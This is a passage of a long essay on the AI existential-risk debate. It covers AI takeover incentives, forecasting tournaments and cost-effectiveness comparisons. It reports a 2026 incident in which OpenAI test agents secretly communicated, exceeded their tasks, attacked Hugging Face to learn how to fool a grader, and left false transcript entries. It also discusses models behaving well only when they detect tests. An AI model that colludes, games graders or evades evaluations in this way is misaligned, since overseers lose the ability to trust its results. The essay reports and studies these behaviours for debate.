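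Whether an AI that dislikes risk would work for pay or rebel depends on the odds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a modest salary would give the AI 99% of the satisfaction it could get from owning everything, and it thinks there is a 90% chance that people will keep paying. Working for humans is then worth about 89% of the maximum. If a takeover had a 50% chance of success and failure left the AI with nothing, rebelling would be worth only 50%, so it would take the salary. If the chance of success were 95%, it would rebel, even though it disliked risk just as much.

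Bensinger argues that leaving humans in charge is also risky for an AI, since they might replace it with another AI that wants something else. He compares this to a group project, where taking control is sometimes the safer option. MacAskill's suggestion therefore looks most useful for moderately powerful AIs that aren't confident they could take control, which might be the ones whose help people need most.

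The distinction between imperfect and catastrophic misalignment persuaded one alignment researcher who shares most of MIRI's pessimism. If an AI is close enough to accepting human correction, it may let people correct its remaining flaws, so small errors would shrink over time. The researcher still doubted that companies would get that close unless they took far more care than they do now.

Matthew Barnett doesn't think powerful AI has to lead to catastrophe, though he accepts several premises that people usually expect an optimist to reject. He thinks AIs will become vastly more powerful than humans and pursue goals, and he finds it highly plausible that their values will differ substantially from ours. But he disagrees with the usual assumptions about, among other things, how likely AIs are to unite against humans, whether people get only one critical try, and how likely misaligned AIs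 are to kill every human.

### What would count as evidence

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a long attack on the book published by Barnett's company, Mechanize, faults Yudkowsky and Soares for relying on parables and for not offering a theory that anyone could test against data. Collier makes a more specific version of this complaint. In 2006, Yudkowsky expected programmers to write AIs by hand, and he concluded that an AI's values would become alien as it improved itself. Companies now grow AIs by training them on human writing, and he draws the same conclusion, partly because AIs are now grown rather than written by hand.

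Collier also thinks the authors are selective with their evidence. They use Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that tried to break up a journalist's marriage in 2023, as an example of AIs developing in alien ways. She says that Sydney acted like a jealous ex-girlfriend, which isn't very alien, and that such hostility had become extremely rare by the time 700 million people were using ChatGPT every week. She agrees that the fixes for this behavior may not work on much more capable systems, but thinks the authors should have mentioned that they exist.

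An argument can be hard to test and still be right. If weak AIs would behave well whether or not their aims were sound, their good behaviour isn't very reassuring. But their bad behaviour is then weak evidence too, so pessimists can't treat Microsoft's Sydney chatbot as strong confirmation while dismissing hundreds of millions of conversations in which chatbots behaved well. The most useful evidence would come from systems that can do serious harm, know what their developers want, and have a reason to do something else.

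### The attack on Hugging Face

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 came closer to this than anything before it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt investigated it for six days at the company's offices and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had been running a cybersecurity test in which each AI agent had to use a particular software flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another.

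About 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate, and they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. They had already found a general way to get the answers without doing the tasks, but they believed the automatic grader would read the record of their work and reject answers obtained by cheating. Most of them therefore attacked Hugging Face to learn how the grader worked and how to fool it. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never switched on the check the agents were worried about.

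Agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned task. Some risked failing their own task, or ended their run early, so that the others could learn something. The investigators also found false entries in about 7% of roughly 1,300 transcripts, though the ones they saw were small and easy to spot.

Pessimists can find most of the first half of the book's argument here. The agents understood what they were supposed to do and pursued the score anyway. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that an AI trained on human writing will absorb human values, since knowing what people want was evidently not enough. The agents didn't need malice to act this way, and Mowshowitz stresses that Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect malice from a superintelligence either, only that it will care about something else more.

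An optimist would point out that the motives were familiar, since students facing an impossible exam might also cheat and help their friends cheat. On this view, the agents learned a bad habit from a badly designed test, and developers can fix that with better tests and training. It is harder to explain in this way why some agents sacrificed their own scores. They may have picked up a general habit of cooperation from human writing or earlier training, but nobody had asked them to cooperate with each other.

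The investigators emphasise different things. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra compares the attack with the typical case public six months earlier, in which a single agent edited its own tests or opened an answer file. She says the attack feels "more than 50% of the way" from such cases to a full AI takeover. She thinks another jump of this size could lead agents to try very hard to maintain a hidden, lasting presence inside an AI company, and she expected the best agents to be capable of this within six months. The agents in this attack weren't trying very hard to escape human notice. She worries that the next ones will, so there may not be another warning this clear.

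The agents tried to fool the grader, but Ryan Greenblatt's shorter summary of the same investigation reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans (Greenblatt 2026). This supports a milder reading. In a typical example of the worst cases, an agent submitted a malicious code change with a misleading description. One commenter on Cotra's post suggested that "rogue agency" might be the wrong term for systems that were just trying very hard to complete a task. That is somewhat reassuring for now, but less so if future systems also try very hard and a human is in the way.

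We can't tell from the numbers how common such behaviour is. The transcripts came from agents that had used the message board, a small minority of those OpenAI launched. The investigators had too much material to read, so they relied heavily on AI tools that were often unreliable. Most of the activity also came from one unreleased model that OpenAI calls "highly persistent", while GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5%. The incident might therefore be better evidence about how OpenAI trained that model than about AI in general.

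The incident supports both halves of Christiano's view fairly well. Researchers learned a great deal from a serious failure that was not fatal, as he said they would. But according to OpenAI's later presentation, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. By July, the company either hadn't noticed or hadn't stopped it.

### When an AI suspects a test

The agents tampered with their records because they thought a grader would read them. Other AIs may likewise behave well because they think someone is watching, which weakens any safety test they can recognise.

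Suppose a new model is equally likely to have sound or unsound aims, and a model with sound aims always passes the test. If a model with unsound aims passes only 20% of the time, a pass raises the probability of sound aims from 50% to 83%. But if a model with unsound aims can usually tell when it is being tested, and therefore passes 90% of the time, a pass raises that probability only from 50% to 53%.

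The same problem affects comparisons between models. If a new model misbehaves in 3% of tests and its predecessor did so in 30%, training may have given the new model better aims, or it may just be better at recognising tests. If its outputs also mention the possibility of a test more often, the second explanation becomes more likely, although a model with good aims could notice the same clues. A failed test is more informative than a passed one, because a model that misbehaves even when it recognises a test may well behave worse when it doesn't.

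Developers can try to make tests more realistic, but the book's defenders doubt this will work for the situation that matters most, in which the AI could actually take over the world. It would be hard to convince a very intelligent AI that it had this power unless it did. Reading the AI's thoughts might help, but Bensinger argues that if developers find it considering a takeover and alter it until it stops, the change might not last once the AI could succeed. He compares them to a ruler who tinkers with his general's mind to stop him wondering whether a coup would work, before the general has an army.

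Christiano thinks researchers can study AIs that behave well only to deceive their trainers, and find out which methods expose them, before the problem becomes dangerous. He accepts that failure would be fatal, but says success would let people study the other problems in the open. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had written out their reasoning in words that people could read, which is largely how the investigators at OpenAI could work out why the attack happened.

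## What happened when people who disagree forecast and argued together

Most of the arguments so far took place in essays and comment threads, where people could choose which objections to answer. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include Philip Tetlock, has instead paid people with opposing views to make forecasts, read each other's reasons and try to change each other's minds.

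### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They had incentives to argue persuasively and forecast accurately.

The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and a 12% chance that it would kill at least a tenth of the world's population within some five-year period. The median superforecaster gave 0.38% and 2.13%. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report that neither group persuaded the other much. The experts were more worried than the superforecasters about every possible cause of extinction, but the difference was much larger for AI. (Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, also gives figures of 6% and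 1% in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). These are for extinction from any cause, and are easy to mistake for the AI estimates.)

Some readers blamed the superforecasters' lack of preparation. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and that a couple of months of discussion alongside a dozen other questions was too little. Others thought the experts spent too much time with people who agreed with them. The institute ran a second study to test whether better preparation and closer contact would help.

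### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The format, adversarial collaboration, requires opponents to describe each other's views fairly and to work out in advance what evidence would change their minds.

Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts, and all had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. For the concerned group, the researchers wanted people who would probably put it above 10%. They started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, then searched more widely among safety researchers and groups such as Epoch AI. The Forecasting Research Institute describes the concerned participants as referrals from Open Philanthropy and the broader effective altruism community.

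The study therefore mostly set people from effective altruism's networks against people with good forecasting records, not rationalists against effective altruists. The researchers chose both groups for their views, so the gap between them doesn't show how common either view is. Nobody in the concerned group started with a forecast above 65%, so the study also included no one as pessimistic as Yudkowsky or Soares.

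The sceptics read Karnofsky's *Most Important Century* essays, and most attended question sessions with experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other group in which they tried to summarise each other's positions. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

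The participants forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers defined this strictly, as extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below one million or its yearly output below $1 trillion for at least a million years. Permanently losing control to AI would not count unless one of these also happened. A commenter on the institute's summary objected to this focus because they thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as an extremely bad outcome of any kind.

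After eight weeks, the median sceptic's estimate had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's had fallen from 25% to 20%. The debate caused little of this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments had begun to respond to AI after the release of GPT-4. One of these three went from 60% to 30%.

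People in adversarial collaborations on other subjects don't always change their minds either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and most of the rest said it was complicated. At least some of those scholars had run new studies with their opponents, while the AI forecasters had mainly each other's arguments to consider.

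### Whether sceptics know the arguments

At the end of the project, participants listed the best arguments on each side. Their summaries of their opponents' case mostly matched what the opponents had written themselves, which makes it hard to explain these sceptics' views by ignorance of the other side's arguments. Karger sees no evidence that people who still disagreed after 50 to 100 hours would have agreed after 1,000, though nobody has tried that.

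Unfamiliarity may matter more among AI researchers in general. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people who work on AI, about two-thirds of them academics. 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and their own survival. Those who knew the concept well were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks. Of the respondents who knew about scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others.

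Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research, but the evidence is fairly weak. Respondents who knew about instrumental convergence tended to be less likely to think the risks overstated. The correlation was only −0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. The causation may run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to learn the terms. The sample also included safety researchers, who would naturally both know the terms and be worried, and most of them came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey. Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed replied.

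Field also gave each respondent one of four short passages to read, three of which warned about dangerous technology. The passages may have made people slightly more concerned, but the data were too weak to show an effect. A longer introduction might have more effect on researchers who are new to the arguments, though it evidently has little on superforecasters who have spent two months on them.

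Field's respondents tended to see future AI either as a controllable tool or as an agent that people might fail to control. This split is close to Karnofsky's old distinction between tools and agents.

### What would change their minds

The participants spent much of their time looking for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a person's mind about a larger question. The researchers wanted cruxes whose answers would be known by 2030. They and the participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and everyone forecast the answers to a few dozen of the best.

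A useful crux is a question whose answer would change a person's estimate and has a reasonable chance of going either way. In the researchers' example, Alice gives a 20% chance of catastrophe. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will show that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. Her estimate would rise to 28% if this happens and fall to 15.7% if it doesn't. The average of those two estimates, weighted by their 35% and 65% probabilities, is her current 20%.

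The researchers used a logarithmic scale to measure how much Alice should expect to learn, so that changes among very small probabilities would count for more. On this scale, she would learn about 2% as much from the answer as from an oracle who told her whether the catastrophe will happen. The questions that ranked highest for the concerned group had similar scores.

Learning the answer to a question brings two people's forecasts together if they disagree about what the answer will be but agree on what it would imply about the risk. Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction at 1% and another at 40%. Both would say 90% if AI caused an enormous economic boom by 2030, and less than 1% if it didn't. They disagree only about whether the boom will happen, so in 2030 their forecasts will nearly match. The study found no crux like this.

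The best one it found was whether METR, or a similar organisation, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI systems could make effective plans to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation outside the laboratory. The researchers illustrate it with a typical pair, a sceptic with the alias Blake and a concerned participant with the alias Yael:

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
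| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance if METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | About 30 points |
| Chance if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | About 19 points |

Blake thought there was a 15% chance that METR would find the abilities, and Yael thought 31.5%. The researchers combined these into 22%. Weighting the two possible gaps by that probability gives an average of about 21.7 points, one point less than at present. On the logarithmic scale, the pair's disagreement shrinks by about 5%.

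So Blake and Yael would disagree more if METR found the dangerous abilities, and less if it didn't. Most of the convergence the researchers expect would come from years passing without such a finding, which would reassure people like Yael. The attack on Hugging Face makes a period like that seem less likely, though the investigators did not report that the agents could do everything the question requires.

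The median sceptic would have reacted more strongly than Blake, going from 0.1% to 1%, but gave METR only a 1% chance of finding such abilities. Some concerned participants would have become less worried, because the finding would show that people were testing AI well enough to catch the problem in time.

Better AI would not necessarily bring the groups closer to agreement. Participants forecast whether AI would be responsible for solving one of several famous open mathematics problems by 2030. The median concerned participant gave this a 10% chance, and the median sceptic gave it 20%. It has now happened. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) reports that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. But in 2023 the median sceptic had said that such a result would not change their estimate of the risk at all, and the concerned group's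 median estimate was slightly lower if it happened than if it didn't.

Economic growth was even less helpful. Of the 22 participants, ten thought a year of more than 15% growth in world output by 2070 would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Some saw such growth as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, and others as a sign that people had learned to control it.

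For each group, the most informative question due by 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds.

### The four main disagreements

Rosenberg and colleagues trace the gap to four expectations about the longer term. One is how long AI will take to surpass people at everything that matters. Both groups thought that by 2100 AI would probably outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of cognitive work. The sceptics put the probability at 90% and the concerned participants put it at 88%. But the sceptics' median estimate for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned participants' was 2045.

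The sceptics expected many important tasks to still need people, robots to improve slowly and businesses to take a long time to adopt new systems. They also saw a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being widely deployed. The concerned participants expected human-level AI to speed up AI research and thought it could affect the physical world through people and computer networks even without robots.

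The groups also disagreed about how often AI would develop goals that lead to human extinction. Sceptics argued that killing everyone would help an AI achieve few of the goals it might have, and that systems trained on human writing would probably absorb human values. Their opponents answered that a very wide range of goals would give an AI reasons to take resources from people or remove them as a threat. They thought somebody would eventually build an AI with an open-ended goal, and that safer AIs with limited goals might not be able to stop it.

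Many sceptics thought killing every human would remain extremely hard because people live in so many places. This explains only part of the gap between the two groups, because when the researchers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median sceptic's answer rose to 1%, while the median concerned participant gave 32%.

The remaining disagreement was about how well society would respond. Sceptics expected early accidents to provoke a strong reaction and thought good but imperfect safeguards would help a lot. Concerned participants doubted that companies and countries in a race would be careful enough.

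### Similar odds over a thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, the researchers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over a much longer period. These were human extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and average well-being below 4 out of 10, in each case because of AI. The medians were much closer:

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
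| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

(These are medians, so the periods don't add up to the totals.)

The wider definition narrows the gap between the groups even for the period before 2100. The concerned group's final estimate of existential catastrophe was more than 160 times the sceptics', but its estimate of the bad outcomes in the wider definition was less than five times theirs. Reporting only the first comparison would make the sceptics seem far less worried about AI than they were. One sceptic thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance.

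Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Karger, took the similar totals to mean that both groups had reason to support many of the same precautions. That seems partly right. But if most of the danger comes after 2200, later generations will have time to deal with it, and work on AI safety now is much less urgent. It is also hard to know how seriously to take anyone's forecast for the year 3000.

### Theory against base rates

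Rosenberg and colleagues thought a difference in what people count as good evidence lay behind these four disagreements. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted predictions that depend on several steps of theory. Blake compared the warnings about AI to the fear that computers would fail at the start of 2000. A demonstration of dangerous abilities in a real system might have made the sceptics more concerned.

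The concerned participants gave more weight to theory. They thought base rates, meaning how often similar things have happened, were a poor guide to something as new as a machine much smarter than people. They also tended to list what would have to go right for humanity to survive, while the sceptics listed what would have to go wrong. Soares and Carlsmith had disagreed about the default outcome in the same way.

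The concerned participants did use history, though, pointing out that on most continents many large mammals died out after humans arrived. This is a base rate too, and it suggests that a less intelligent species does badly when a more intelligent one appears. The record of earlier technologies is far more reassuring. Forecasters have to decide which of these AI resembles more, and they can't settle that by counting past cases.

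Some of the gap may come from having to express ignorance as a single number. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the example of a die that has a star on one side and might have stars on three others. You could reasonably answer one in six if asked how confident you are that a star will come up, but you might answer four in six if asked whether one could. Forecasters may likewise get a low number for AI if they count only demonstrated dangers, and a high one if they count every danger that nobody has ruled out.

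Differing trust in theory is a plausible explanation for the disagreement, but the researchers inferred it from what participants wrote and said rather than testing it directly. They don't know why people differ in this way. Some people may trust the theory because they already believe its conclusion. It would help to know whether the same participants divide in the same way over a subject unrelated to AI. Effective altruists also differ among themselves in how much they trust theory. Karnofsky's early distrust of the Singularity Institute's sweeping arguments was similar to that of the sceptics who later read his essays.

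### Whose forecasts came true

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. On four measures of AI progress, the experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, and the superforecasters had given 9.7%. For AI's gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the experts had given 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. Christiano had thought the gold medal about as unlikely as the experts did, while Yudkowsky had thought it more likely.

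This is a reason to trust the experts more about how fast AI improves. A single typical question favours them by about 2.5 to 1. Multiplying the probabilities for all four questions gives about 65 to 1, but that assumes the questions were independent. They all depended on how quickly similar AI systems improved, so the true figure is probably much closer to 2.5.

Across all 38 questions, though, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The experts were even more over-optimistic than the superforecasters about climate technology. For example, they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts may generally expect quick progress in the technologies they study, and with AI they were closer to being right.

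Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, which were to assume no change and to assume that the current trend would continue. This somewhat supports the sceptics' presumption that the world changes slowly. But many of the questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, where such rules do well, and the superforecasters' caution made their forecasts about AI badly wrong.

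The institute also found that the correlation between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of each risk by 2100 was close to zero. Even a strong correlation would have been hard to interpret, because most research on forecasting skill covers questions that resolve within two years.

A good forecasting record is therefore a poor reason to adopt someone's estimate for 2100, but a forecasting mistake can still matter if the estimate depended on it. Sceptics who gave a low estimate because they expected AI to improve slowly should now raise it. Those who were relying on people to keep powerful AI under control have much less reason to change theirs, since AI winning a mathematics medal is very weak evidence about whether people can control it.

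### The 2026 forecasts

The superforecasters seem to have taken their mistake about AI's speed seriously. In the 2022 tournament, they expected AI to win the Olympiad gold medal five years later than the experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly questions AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute reports that in spring 2026, the panel's superforecasters expected AGI in 2047 if it arrived this century, three years earlier than its experts did. They also expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did.

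Experts and superforecasters now also have similar views about smaller disasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public 35%.

The panel also considered a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert gave this a 2% chance by 2100 if AI was still only a capable assistant in 2030, and a 10% chance if by then it could match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks. Faster progress therefore raised the median forecast about fivefold, whereas the concerned participants and the sceptics in 2023 had differed by a factor of more than 160. The comparison is rough because the people and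 the exact events were different, but it suggests that the two groups could agree completely about how fast AI will improve and still disagree about most of the risk.

In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before a larger one killed a tenth of the world's people. The panel finished answering in June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face.

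## How a probability of catastrophe becomes a priority

Two people who agree that AI has a 20% chance of causing human extinction can still disagree about whether the next donation should go to AI safety or to malaria nets. The choice also depends on how much they think the donation would reduce the danger, whose lives they count, and how small a chance of success they will accept.

### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

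Effective altruists often define Karnofsky's three criteria so that multiplying them gives the good done by spending one more dollar on a problem. Scale, which he called importance, is the good that would come from solving 1% of the problem. Tractability is the percentage of the problem that a 1% increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness is the percentage by which one more dollar would increase those resources, so it is high when hardly anyone is working on the problem.

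As an invented example, suppose that AI has a 20% chance of killing all 8.2 billion people, that the world spends $1 billion a year on preventing this, and that each 1% increase in spending removes 0.001% of the danger. A donor who adds $10 million raises spending by 1% and saves 16,400 lives on average, at about $610 each. If the world already spends $10 billion a year, the same donation raises spending by only 0.1%, and the cost per life is about $6,100.

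Donors can find out roughly how much money already goes to a problem, and they can at least argue about its scale, but they usually have to guess at its tractability. For AI, that means guessing how future research will affect machines that nobody has built.

### Counting only people alive now

Malaria nets and similar programmes provide a benchmark for spending on AI safety. According to GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, the average cost of saving a life in 2022–2024 ranged from $3,500 for vitamin A supplements to $5,500 for nets. At roughly $5,000 per life, $1 billion saves 200,000 lives. With a world population of 8.2 billion, $1 billion spent on AI safety would have to cut the chance of extinction by 200,000 / 8.2 billion, or about 0.0024 percentage points, to save as many lives on average.

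How hard that is depends partly on how large the risk is. In the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week debate, the median concerned participant ended with an estimate of 20% and the median sceptic with 0.12%. $1 billion has to remove about one part in 8,000 of a 20% risk, but about one part in 50 of a 0.12% risk.

The effect of the spending matters as much as the size of the risk, and people know even less about it. The two groups' estimates of the risk differed by a factor of about 170, and thoughtful people might differ by as much about what $1 billion would achieve. A sceptic who knows of some cheap and obvious precautions should perhaps fund AI safety, while someone who expects doom but thinks that alignment research almost never helps should fund something else.

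Trials can show how many deaths bed nets prevent by comparing villages with and without them, but nobody can run such a trial on human extinction, so people rely on judgement. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill suggest that $1 billion, carefully spent, has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe (quoted in Thorstad (2025), *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*). Counting only people alive now, that chance amounts to an expected 82,000 lives saved, at a cost of about $12,200 each. Nets would save more lives for the same money, but Greaves and MacAskill meant their figure as a lower bound, and an estimate only three times higher would make AI spending the better option.

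The $5,000 benchmark is also rough. GiveWell (2021) explains that the next donation may do less good than the average one. In its example, the first $1 million of nets goes to the areas with the most malaria and saves lives for $5,000 each, while the next $2 million saves them for $8,000 each. An extra $1 billion might raise the cost considerably, which would make AI safety look better by comparison. Two other facts favour the malaria programmes. They mostly save small children, who have most of their lives ahead of them, and if AI killed everyone in 2080, most of today's adults would already have died of something else.

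### Why governments and donors may reach different answers

Many people who worry about AI think the lives of people alive today are reason enough to act. In *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022), Scott Alexander points out that unaligned AI might kill anyone now under about 50, along with everyone they know. He finds it odd to argue for preventing this by first asking people to care about their descendants in the year 30,000.

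Alexander makes a similar calculation. A one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse is worth about 7,000 lives, which GiveWell's charities could save for about $30 million. He thinks spending $30 million on reducing the risk could probably achieve a much better chance than that. The conclusion depends on this guess, and he doesn't say much to support it.

Alexander does describe a case where caring about the far future would change the answer. Suppose you could either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or have a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill ten billion. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is equivalent to saving 100 million lives for someone who counts only the present generation. A longtermist would strongly prefer the chance to prevent the war. But Alexander admits he had to invent the poverty option to make the two equal,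 and he doubts such choices come up much.

Carl Shulman has long argued that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes. He and Elliott Thornley do this analysis for the United States in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes* (2023). They start with Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these imply about a 1.85% chance per decade of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people. On these estimates, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

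Shulman and Thornley propose a package of precautions against all three dangers. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to reduce the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million per life, the lowest of the US Department of Transportation's figures, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. They then assume that the government pays the full cost upfront and gets the benefit only after ten years. Discounting at 7% a year leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost. About $510 billion of that would go to Americans already alive.

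Shulman and Thornley think longtermism would be a poor basis for this policy. If losing all future generations is an overwhelming loss, a government should impose almost any hardship on its citizens to make extinction slightly less likely, and voters would soon replace a government that did. They also doubt that the extra sacrifices would achieve much, because precautions overlap. If two measures would each halve a 1% risk, the first removes half a percentage point and the second only a quarter of a point.

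This is a strong case for government spending, but it does not show that a donor should choose AI over malaria. Counting everyone in the world, a 0.1-percentage-point reduction in the chance of five billion deaths saves an expected five million lives, at $80,000 each. Even with Shulman and Thornley's preferred estimate of 0.5 points, each life costs $16,000. That is far less than the $7 million a government is prepared to pay to save a life, but a donor can save one for less by funding malaria nets.

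The comparison is a little unfair to AI safety, because the $400 billion covers a large package and the first measures a donor could fund might be far better than the average. Shulman and Thornley put spending on preventing AI catastrophes at under $100 million a year when they wrote. But the problem will become less neglected if people keep acting on this argument. In a comment on *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, someone who had written on the subject for 80,000 Hours guessed that returns fall by a factor of 10 to 100 after the first $1 billion spent on existential risk. A person who cares only about the near term could then easily prefer nets. The commenter thought that common-sense concern for future generations, well short of strong longtermism, was enough to justify much more spending.

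MacAskill raised a different worry about leaving out the far future in a reply to Alexander's post. Someone who cares only about people alive today might accept a substantial risk of extinction to get aligned AI sooner, if it might give those people an endless and blissful digital life. People who joined because they feared for their own lives might also drift away if AI progress slowed. And they would have less reason to worry that people might solve alignment and then use AI to make bad values permanent. MacAskill still agreed that a sane world would do far more about these risks even if everyone cared only about the next 20 years.

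### Adding future generations

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*, the short essay that Karnofsky's friends gave him to read, argues that utilitarians should put reducing existential risk ahead of settling space quickly. Every second of delay wastes an enormous number of lives that could be lived in other star systems. But the galaxies will last for billions of years, so arriving ten million years late would waste 1% or less of that time, while going extinct first would waste all of it. Bostrom concludes that utilitarians should accept a delay of more than ten million years to reduce the chance of existential catastrophe by one percentage point.

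Greaves and MacAskill generalise the point in *The case for strong longtermism*. They start by observing that we may be early in history, with only 5,000 years of it recorded so far. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley add the moral premise that it doesn't matter when something good or bad happens. If the expected number of future people is enormous, the effects of our actions on them will often matter more than everything else those actions do.

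Suppose we also count future people, and that there will be a thousand times as many of them as there are people alive today, a low estimate by Bostrom's standards. A 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing extinction then saves about 82 million lives on average instead of 82,000, at about $12 per life instead of $12,200.

People who think nobody loses anything if a happy person never comes into existence can reject this calculation immediately. Others accept it but question how widely it applies. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney distinguish the minimal form that the standard arguments establish from a more expansive view, and reach no firm conclusion about which is more plausible. On the minimal view, the next $1 billion might do the most good by protecting the far future even if the next $10 trillion would not.

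### Why a high risk can make prevention less valuable

In *High risk, low reward*, David Thorstad, whose estimate was the lowest in the table of Carlsmith's reviewers, objects that people who believe the risk of extinction is high should usually place less value on reducing it. He grants for the sake of argument that future people count and that we should maximise expected value.

He begins with a simple model of Ord's. Suppose every century of human existence has the same value, *v*, and humanity faces the same risk of extinction, *r*, in each one. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − *r*, of surviving two is (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future, summed over all centuries, is *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. At a risk of 20% per century, this is 4*v*, or the value of four centuries, and at 0.1% it is 999*v*.

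Now imagine that somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by *f* × *r*. Surviving it is worth *v*/*r*, which includes this century and the expected future after it. The gain is therefore:

(*f* × *r*) × (*v*/*r*) = *f* × *v*

Removing 1% of the danger is worth 1% of a century, whether the danger is 20% or 0.02%. When the risk is high, the action is more likely to save humanity, but something else will probably destroy humanity soon afterwards, so the two effects cancel out.

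The result is worse for pessimists if the action removes a fixed number of percentage points. Cutting the risk by one point is then worth half a century if the risk starts at 2%, but only a twentieth of a century if it starts at 20%.

Thorstad tries to defend the pessimists' case for reducing risk by assuming that later centuries are more valuable. Suppose the tenth century from now is worth 100 times as much as this one, the twentieth 400 times, and so on. Removing 10% of this century's risk is then worth 495 times as much as this century if the risk is 2% per century, but only 4.5 times as much if it is 20%. He also considers an action that permanently cuts the risk by 10%, this time with all centuries equally valuable. If the starting risk is 20%, that action is worth only about half as much as this century.

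*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) models how people weigh the present against the future. In the model, a greater threat of extinction makes people more impatient, so they have less incentive to invest in preventing it.

If Ord's simple model were right, people who expected humanity to survive would have the most reason to work on existential risk, while pessimists should help people alive today. A commenter on Mathers (2025), *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, notes that people do basically the opposite.

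### Whether the danger is temporary

Thorstad thinks pessimists' best response is to claim that we live in what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a time of perils, in which the risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives.

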